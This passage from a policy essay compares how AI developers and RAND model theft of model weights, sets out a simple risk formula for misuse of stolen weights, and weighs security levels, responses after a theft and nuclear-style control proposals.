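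Google DeepMind also ties its security to what a model can do, but it considers who could steal the model too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the company's September 2025 framework, in which Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological and similar weapons have low to medium resources, so they probably pose less of a theft risk than a large criminal group. This is a good reason to think that such people won't steal the weights themselves, but they could still download them if a more capable thief put them online.

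In RAND's 2024 report, a developer decides which of five levels of attacker it wants to stop, and that level determines how much security it needs. When RAND asked experts how feasible each method of theft was, it told them to consider whether the attacker would be willing to use it, given the cost and risk. RAND also points out that making many attempts raises the chance that one succeeds.

RAND says much less about what happens after a theft. It calls abuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible", because the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into). Those are enough to run the model, but using it to kill people takes a good deal more. RAND was studying theft, and it left others to determine which models are dangerous. Its estimates mislead only readers who treat the chance of a theft as the chance of a catastrophe.

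| | What leads to stronger security | Intent | Number of attackers | Practical barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model's abilities | Considered for customers, assumed for thieves | Expects more attacks, without an estimate | Cited for nuclear weapons; partly built into other thresholds |
| Anthropic, earlier rules | A model's abilities | Assumed | Counts people who could do harm | Considered through the attacker's skill |
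| Google DeepMind | A model's abilities | Assumed | No estimate in the passage Zhang quotes | Considers whether those who would benefit could steal the model |
| RAND | The attackers a developer wants to stop | Considers willingness to steal, assumes misuse | Notes that more attempts raise the odds | Detailed for theft, brief for misuse |

### Profiles of attackers

In April 2026, Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of 12 AI developers. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert" in biology and similar fields. The start-up Magic is unusually specific about hacking and describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Anthropic describes attackers who want weapons of mass destruction but none who want to hack. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe any attackers. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek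 and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although nobody can withdraw their models after release.

Vague descriptions of attackers make tests hard to compare. One company may show that its model doesn't help "low-skilled" people and another that its model does, but the first may have tested office workers and the second biology students. Zhang therefore proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes before designing a test.

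| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Does things that specialists thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Mastery and original ideas |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | 100 or more, with ways to preserve knowledge when people leave |
| Equipment | Whatever the public can get | Large, permanent facilities |
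| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory, and prepares for several months. This person already knows the subject, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps trained biologists to plan, rather than whether it answers beginners' questions. Zhang mistakenly puts the researcher in the tier of people who can run a model themselves, despite saying they have used little beyond ordinary consumer chatbots. Someone with only that experience couldn't do much with stolen weights until somebody else set up the model.

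The evidence behind the money tiers also suggests that the cost of running a stolen model is a barrier. Zhang cites a study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. At the late 2026 rent for eight B300 chips, $50,000 would run a model the size of Kimi K3 for about 24 days, leaving nothing for the attack. But a plotter with a few specific questions might need the server for only an afternoon.

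Time is less of an obstacle. Zhang also uses a study of terrorism in the United States that found planning times for 272 cases. A quarter took 20 days or less to plan, and half took 95 days or less, which is shorter than the four to seven months by which the best closed models lead free ones. But most of these cases were presumably shootings, bombings and other attacks far simpler than making a biological weapon.

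Zhang wants independent auditors to check that companies test what their profiles call for, and a public register that records the profiles before the results are known, which would make it harder for companies to choose a convenient attacker afterwards. But none of the six attributes covers motive, because Zhang set out to classify the capacities that help people do harm. A completed profile can help a company measure what a model would do for a radicalised microbiologist, but it doesn't show how many such people exist.

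In their November 2026 framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues consider more factors: where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it makes possible, and how well society could cope. Society's defences include some of the practical barriers, such as rules that make DNA suppliers check their orders. Under the framework, a release is unacceptable when the danger exceeds society's ability to absorb it. However, the framework has no common unit for comparing the two, so developers must rely on overall judgement and could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

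Tse and colleagues sort possible users into ordinary people, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. An ordinary person doesn't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. So they want developers to test the most harmful version that a well-resourced group could make. They recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier, because those models add little to what people can already get. As in Zhang's paper, the groups differ in skill and resources, not in how likely they are to want to hurt anyone.

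### A simple formula for the risk

None of these documents puts the number of holders, their motives and the alternatives into one calculation, but a simple formula can. Once someone has stolen the weights, the yearly risk from misuse is roughly

**risk = N × p × (s₁ − s₀) × H**

where N is the number of people or groups that hold the weights, p is the chance that each attempts serious harm in a year, s₁ is an attacker's chance of success with the stolen model, s₀ is the chance with the best alternative, and H is the harm from one success. The difference s₁ − s₀ matters because some attackers would have succeeded anyway.

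Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 holders each have a 0.1 percent chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and that the stolen model raises their chance of success from 3 to 5 percent. The expected number of extra successful attacks is then 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. With a single holder, it is 0.00002 a year, or one every 50,000 years. The table varies these invented numbers.

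| Case | Holders | Chance of an attempt | Success with best alternative | Success with stolen model | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many holders | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 5% | 0.02 |
| One holder | 1 | 0.1% | 3% | 5% | 0.00002 |
| One holder who is certain to attack | 1 | 100% | 3% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Many holders, motive ten times rarer | 1,000 | 0.01% | 3% | 5% | 0.002 |
| Many holders, better free model | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 5% | 0.002 |
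| Many holders, much better stolen model | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 23% | 0.2 |

In this example, a far more capable stolen model raises the risk tenfold. A motive that is ten times rarer, or a free model that is nearly as good, lowers it by the same factor. Publication can matter more than capability. Going from one holder to 1,000 raises the risk 1,000-fold, while even a perfect model would raise it only about 50-fold over the first row, because the chance of success can't go above 100 percent.

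Even a careful thief may lose control of the weights. If a state steals them and there is a 5 percent chance that its copy leaks to 1,000 others, the expected number of extra successes is about 0.001 a year. About 98 percent of that comes from the possible leak, and the rest from the state's own copy.

The risk depends on the number of attackers, which doesn't rise in proportion to downloads. The first people to seek out a stolen model may be much more likely to misuse it than the hobbyists who follow, so it would be a mistake to apply the same 0.1 percent rate however many people have the file. With a million holders, that rate would mean 1,000 attempts at serious harm every year, which seems far too high for biological attacks, though perhaps too low for fraud.

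Using averages can also make the formula overstate the risk, if the people most eager to attack are less competent than most, as Aum's leaders seem to have been. It understates the risk if a few of them are trained biologists whom the model helps a great deal.

When a rival steals a model to speed up its own AI research, one holder is enough to cause the harm. The chance of use is close to 100 percent, because few would take the risk of stealing such a model and then not use it, so there is no need to estimate motive separately. OpenAI's framework fits this case well, because stronger security is the only protection it lists for a model that reaches the High threshold for speeding up AI research.

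### Is access overrated?

A sceptic could say that companies concentrate on access and capability because they can measure them. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger closely is that it can test for the relevant abilities. A laboratory trial can measure whether a model helps beginners, and a computer log can record who opened the weights. No similar test can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, so analyses tend to leave that number out, which amounts to assuming that someone will attack.

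The sceptic is right about this gap, but a better reason to concentrate on access is that a company can control it. Anthropic can reduce the number of employees who can reach its weights, but it can do very little about how many people join a violent cult. Because the formula multiplies its factors, halving the number of holders halves the risk however common the motive is.

Motive still determines how much that reduction is worth. If each success did $4 trillion of damage, Bunn's figure for a nuclear attack, the expected loss in the first row of the table would be $80 billion a year. If the motive were a thousand times rarer, it would be $80 million. As protection against such attacks, a security programme that cost $500 million a year could be worth buying in the first case but not in the second. A company can therefore choose the right kind of protection without estimating motive, but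 it can't work out how much to spend on it.

Companies also haven't measured capability well. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text. A company that tests on a small budget may therefore underestimate what a thief with a rented server could do.

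People who defend the focus on access reply that intent is hidden and can change. A developer can't tell which of its staff might one day want to publish the weights, and a government that steals them for research could later use them in a war. This is a good reason not to rely on anyone's present intentions, but a much weaker reason to ignore motive altogether, because an analyst can estimate how often people attempt mass murder without knowing what any individual intends. Very few attempts to make biological or nuclear weapons are known, and some probably remain secret, but not thousands every year.

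States also take time to change their intentions, and free models may catch up with the stolen one in the meantime. The argument from hidden intent is therefore much stronger for nuclear material, which keeps its value.

Defenders can also point out that open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues write. Tse and colleagues add that a developer can reverse a decision to keep a model closed, but not a decision to publish it. This is a strong reason to wait when more testing might reveal a danger, since a few months' delay does much less harm than a permanent mistake. If a thief publishes the weights, the developer can no longer choose to wait.

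But the extra risk from a permanent release lasts only until a free model becomes as good. In the first row of the table, the theft adds 0.02 successes a year, which would total one over 50 years if no free model caught up, but only 0.01 if one caught up after six months. Irreversibility therefore matters most when the stolen model is far ahead of free ones.

Özcan and colleagues also warn that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". It is some evidence, just as the absence of nuclear terrorism was evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is limited evidence about the next model. If earlier open-weight models hardly improved an attacker's chances, they would have caused almost no extra disasters even if many people had wanted to cause one. We therefore can't tell from the record whether few people are willing to attack or many are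 waiting for a better tool.

The most serious objection to the formula is that easier attacks may attract new attackers. The formula includes only the improvement in each attacker's chances, but someone who attacks only because they have the stolen model adds their whole chance of success. A fuller version is N × (p₁s₁ − p₀s₀) × H, where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an attempt without and with the stolen model. Suppose the chance that each of 1,000 holders attempts an attack doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, while their chance of success rises from 3 to 5 percent as before. The expected number of extra successes more than triples, from 0.02 to 0.07 a year, compared with the case where attempts stay the same.

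How often access creates new attackers depends on the crime. Many ordinary criminals started using Cobalt Strike once cracked copies became common, so a better hacking model would probably attract new users too. There is little evidence about mass killing. Levi's work suggests that some cautious groups would reconsider if their chances of success improved, but Aum tried despite poor odds, and most people wouldn't try even if they were likely to succeed. A threat model for hacking should therefore assume that a leak creates new attackers, while one for biological attacks should treat this as a possibility and show how much its results depend on it.

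Finally, defenders argue that averages hide the rare attacks that cause most of the harm. If 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks with a stolen model cost $10 million each and one cost $4 trillion, the average would be about $4 billion, and more than 99 percent of it would come from the single worst attack. An analyst who looked only at typical cases, such as fraud and ransomware, would judge the stolen model hundreds of times less dangerous than it was.

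The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure. If only one in a million successful attacks were of the worst kind, the average would fall to $14 million. Extreme attacks also face the greatest practical barriers, and the fewest people have a motive to attempt them, so it would be wrong to combine a fraudster's motive and chance of success with the harm of an epidemic. A developer would do better to apply the formula separately to fraud, hacking and biological attacks, with different numbers of attackers and different alternatives for each, and then add the results.

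## What could protect weights, and what could be done after a theft?

A developer has little influence over who wants to do harm, but it can make its weights harder to steal. Before a theft, the weights sit in a small number of data centres, and guarding them is much like guarding uranium. Afterwards there is nothing to recover, so the response has to be more like the response to leaked software.

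### Five levels of security

RAND sets out five security levels, one for each of its levels of attacker. Each level adds to the measures of the one below.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, regular updates, access logs | Small; ordinary commercial products are enough |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security tests | Security staff on call at all times |
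| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage; several people approve sensitive access | Fewer staff can work directly with the weights |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Much slower, less convenient work |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; extremely trusted suppliers | Years of preparation and new technology |

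Levels 1 and 2 are mostly standard good practice. At level 3 the company also has to protect the weights from its own staff, so employees use the model through a program that makes the file hard to copy. Some of RAND's experts said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. A good program eases this conflict, because most employees then don't need direct access to the file.

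RAND calls for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, one attack in 100 would get through two layers and one in 10,000 would get through four. But this calculation, like Mueller's, assumes that the chances are independent. One bribed administrator might let an attacker through several layers at once, and an attacker who found a forgotten copy on a less secure server would bypass them all.

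RAND's description of the levels doesn't include their cost, but money is probably not the main obstacle for the richest developers. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. A $500 million-a-year security programme would use 0.6 percent of that each year.

Stronger security also takes time and slows research, and money can't easily solve either problem. Level 4 reduces productivity much more than the levels below it, and level 5 requires companies to rethink how they build data centres. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

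### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two unnamed people put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same report placed both below it. The difference matters because a company below level 3 may not reliably stop theft by criminal syndicates or its own employees. On either account, neither company could count on stopping a capable state.

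On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that advance its models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

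Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months and a theft of the new model would erase it. Six weeks is about 15 percent of nine months, so the delay would save as much of the lead as it used up, on average, if it cut the chance of theft by 15 percentage points. A smaller cut would be enough if the delay also made misuse less likely, or if other American companies preserved the national lead in the meantime. Six weeks is long enough to fix known weaknesses but not to rebuild a data centre, so the delay alone is unlikely to take Anthropic to level 4.

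*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that American companies shouldn't push the frontier until they can stop state hackers, because China could steal their lead. The post cites a break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, when the security start-up Hacktron took over two employee accounts. Taking over an account falls far short of copying a terabyte of weights, but a theft could begin that way. Harjas's argument is strongest for a model that could automate AI research, and much weaker for one that free models will match within months.

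### The case against despair

Some people think companies can't stop state hackers, or could do so only by crippling their own research. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts much of this argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He agrees that no company could tolerate measures that halved its research speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. He also thinks requiring security clearances for everyone would be unworkable, since many essential researchers aren't American citizens.

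Brundage is optimistic because the weights file is enormous and almost nobody, not even most researchers, needs direct access to it. A data centre could therefore send out the model's answers without letting the file leave. He compares this to the private keys behind secure websites. Billions of people rely on those keys every day, and the organisations that hold them routinely keep them from being stolen.

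Because model weights are such large files, limiting how fast data can leave a server could greatly slow a theft. Suppose a server with eight chips writes 3,000 tokens a second for all its users, at about four bytes each, or roughly one gigabyte a day. If its outgoing data were capped at that rate, a thief would need almost four years to smuggle out a model the size of Kimi K3. But 1,000 such servers together send out that much data in less than a day and a half, so a single limit for the whole data centre would achieve little. Each server would need its own limit and some check that the outgoing data really was answers. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

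Brundage also wants more investment in confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but it wasn't ready for commercial use in 2024. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* in 2026 still ranked it fourth in importance among all the work AI security needs, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of that paper's authors work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring, so they have an interest in several of its recommendations, though less obviously in these two.

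Brundage wants to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one, which would discourage a rival state that can train its own models. This is the wrong test for criminals and activists, who could never afford to train a frontier model and will compare stealing one with downloading a free model.

He wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. If the leading companies were still only around level 3 more than a year and a half later, he may be right about what is possible, but companies may get there as slowly as the pessimists expect. Part of the problem is that a company whose model is stolen may lose nothing if the public never finds out, while the public bears the risk. This is a good reason for governments to share the cost of security. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and argues that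 the U.S. government should treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility.

### What protecting the weights leaves exposed

Even perfectly guarded weights wouldn't stop a rival from learning how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a companion study from RAND, covers the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A spy may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limits on how fast data can leave a server don't protect this knowledge.

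Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such insights and propose five levels of protection. Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, or splitting up knowledge so that few people know all of it. The lower levels extend ordinary company practice. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

Those restrictions could cause a developer to lose the lead they were meant to protect. Brundage notes that compartmentalisation leaves fewer people who could solve each research problem, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blamed similar divisions for some failures of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Brundage therefore doubts that it is practical for companies to protect most of their algorithmic secrets, though he thinks some are worth guarding for a while.

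Stolen weights and stolen training methods also help different people. A criminal gang with a rented server could use stolen weights immediately but could do very little with a better training method, because it has no training cluster. A rival company with thousands of chips could use both. Developers can therefore protect the public from most criminals and terrorists by securing only the weights, but they can't protect their technological lead that way.

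### What carries over from threat reduction

Several of the American-funded measures in Russia have close equivalents in a data centre. Storing weights in fewer places resembles moving uranium into fewer buildings, and logging every copy and use resembles the inventory systems. Both sets of measures are meant to stop insiders as well as burglars.

A developer can also do the equivalent of removing nuclear material altogether by deleting model versions it no longer needs, starting with test versions that never had refusal training. Deletion is inexpensive and needs no guards afterwards, but it helps only if the company knows where all its copies are.

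Counting is less useful for weights than for uranium. If a uranium store should hold 100 kilograms and holds 95, something is wrong. But a developer can confirm that all ten of its authorised copies of the weights are in place and still not know that an eleventh exists elsewhere. The developer has to catch the copying as it happens, so monitoring is more important than inventory.

### After a theft

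After a theft, the developer's greatest remaining advantage is that it still has the model. It can run its own copy without safeguards to find out what the thief could do with it. If the model can find flaws in widely used software, the developer can warn the software's makers and help fix the flaws before the thief exploits them. The NSA apparently gave Microsoft such a warning. A developer that hid a theft to protect its reputation would lose the chance to do this.

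Before a theft happens, companies need to know whom to call, which defenders should get early access to the model, and who will decide what to tell the public. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked incident-response plans third for cost-effectiveness and dedicated channels for sharing threats and incidents second for importance.

Takedown notices can slow the spread of a published copy, as Meta's did for LLaMA, but they can't stop it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint. Cloud companies could check customers who rent large servers and cut off anyone who runs stolen weights, if the companies can recognise those weights.

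The last line of defence is to protect the places where harm would happen. Hospitals can install updates, water plants can keep manual controls, and DNA suppliers can check orders. These measures work equally well whether an attacker uses a stolen model, a free one or none. They also remain useful when the next model comes out, whereas guarding weights has to start again.

### Proposals modelled on nuclear nonproliferation

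*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out the most developed nuclear-style plan. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that record every chip and every resale. Inspectors and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were where they should be, and the chips themselves could check their location and switch off if smuggled abroad.

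Chips are physical objects made by very few companies, so this part of the comparison is reasonable. Controlling chips works much better against training a model than against running a stolen one. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but eight can run Kimi K3. A government that kept track of 99.9 percent of a million chips would still lose track of 1,000, enough for 125 such servers. Dick Cheney made the same point about Soviet warheads. Tracking where chips are also doesn't stop a thief from renting them.

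Hendrycks and colleagues want weights to be secure enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would publish a model on principle, but they don't aim to stop superpowers. They argue that doing so could take years and would force American companies to remove many of their best researchers, because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers in most of these companies. They also think public release of a model able to help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state.

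The simple risk formula supports that last judgement for mass-casualty attacks, but not for the theft of a model that speeds up AI research.

In another part of their plan, weak security against rivals is partly deliberate. They expect states to deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, much as nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation. The threat is credible only if each side can get into the other's systems. Their example escalation ladder lists stealing weights as covert sabotage. Someone who doubts that such a standoff would be stable has good reason to want stronger security than they propose.

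They also suggest that developers could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not this is true, to make thieves afraid to rely on a stolen copy. A bluff would take little effort, but the announcement might also scare customers, and a real backdoor would be a weakness in the developer's own product.

One proposal is an international agreement not to publicly release the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Such limits become outdated quickly. A ban based on the test on which o3 beat most virologists might already be too late, because free models have probably reached that level.

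*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities. Government agencies would set the safeguards for each level, and independent examiners inside the companies would check them. Currently, each developer decides how much protection is enough. The agencies would have to move models down the scale as freely downloadable models caught up. Otherwise, companies would spend heavily on guarding weights that offer almost nothing beyond what anyone can download.

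### Would rivals help secure each other's weights?

The United States paid to guard Russian warheads because it feared what a third party might do with them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that programme and suggest that the United States could similarly encourage China to keep track of its AI chips. This kind of cooperation would be harder for weights, because each government may want to steal the other's. American spies had little use for a Russian warhead, but they might find a Chinese frontier model very useful, and Chinese spies are even more likely to find an American one useful while American models lead. Each government would also not want the other to inspect its defences.

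The US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear criminals, terrorists and activists, so they could exchange general advice on preventing insider theft or agree to warn each other about dangerous weights in circulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes steps the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Such a hotline could carry a warning about a leak by a third party, but it would be of little use if one of the two governments had stolen the weights.

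Publication is another obstacle. Helping a Chinese company secure its weights would achieve nothing if the company published them a month later. A security agreement would therefore have to cover which models either side may release, which is a much larger concession for companies whose business depends on open weights.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants a much broader deal in which both countries slow AI development, because he thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. A slowdown would give security teams time to reach the higher levels. It could also make theft more tempting, since stealing a model would be one way for each side to check whether the other was cheating.

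### Which measures are worth having

The choice between the two comparisons affects the expensive measures much more than the cheap ones.

| Measure | If weights are like nuclear material | If weights are like ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Security up to level 3 | Worth having | Worth having, to protect a costly asset |
| Incident plans, warnings and patching | Worth having | Worth having |
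| Checks on DNA orders | Worth having | Worth having anyway, because of free models |
| Levels 4 and 5 | Worth a large loss of research speed | Rarely worth it |
| Tracking every advanced chip | Worth trying | Too costly for the benefit |
| A ban on publishing the most capable models | Worth having, or nobody would need to steal them | Harmful to research and competition |
| Helping a rival secure its weights | Worth having where the rival agrees | A gift to a competitor |
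| Lawsuits against companies that use stolen weights | Too late to prevent the main harm | Worth having |

Governments can start work on levels 4 and 5 before the argument is settled. Confidential computing and secure hardware take years to develop, but funding that research doesn't slow a company down. If a later model turns out to be dangerous enough to need the strictest protection, its developer could apply it to that model alone and leave the rest easy to use.
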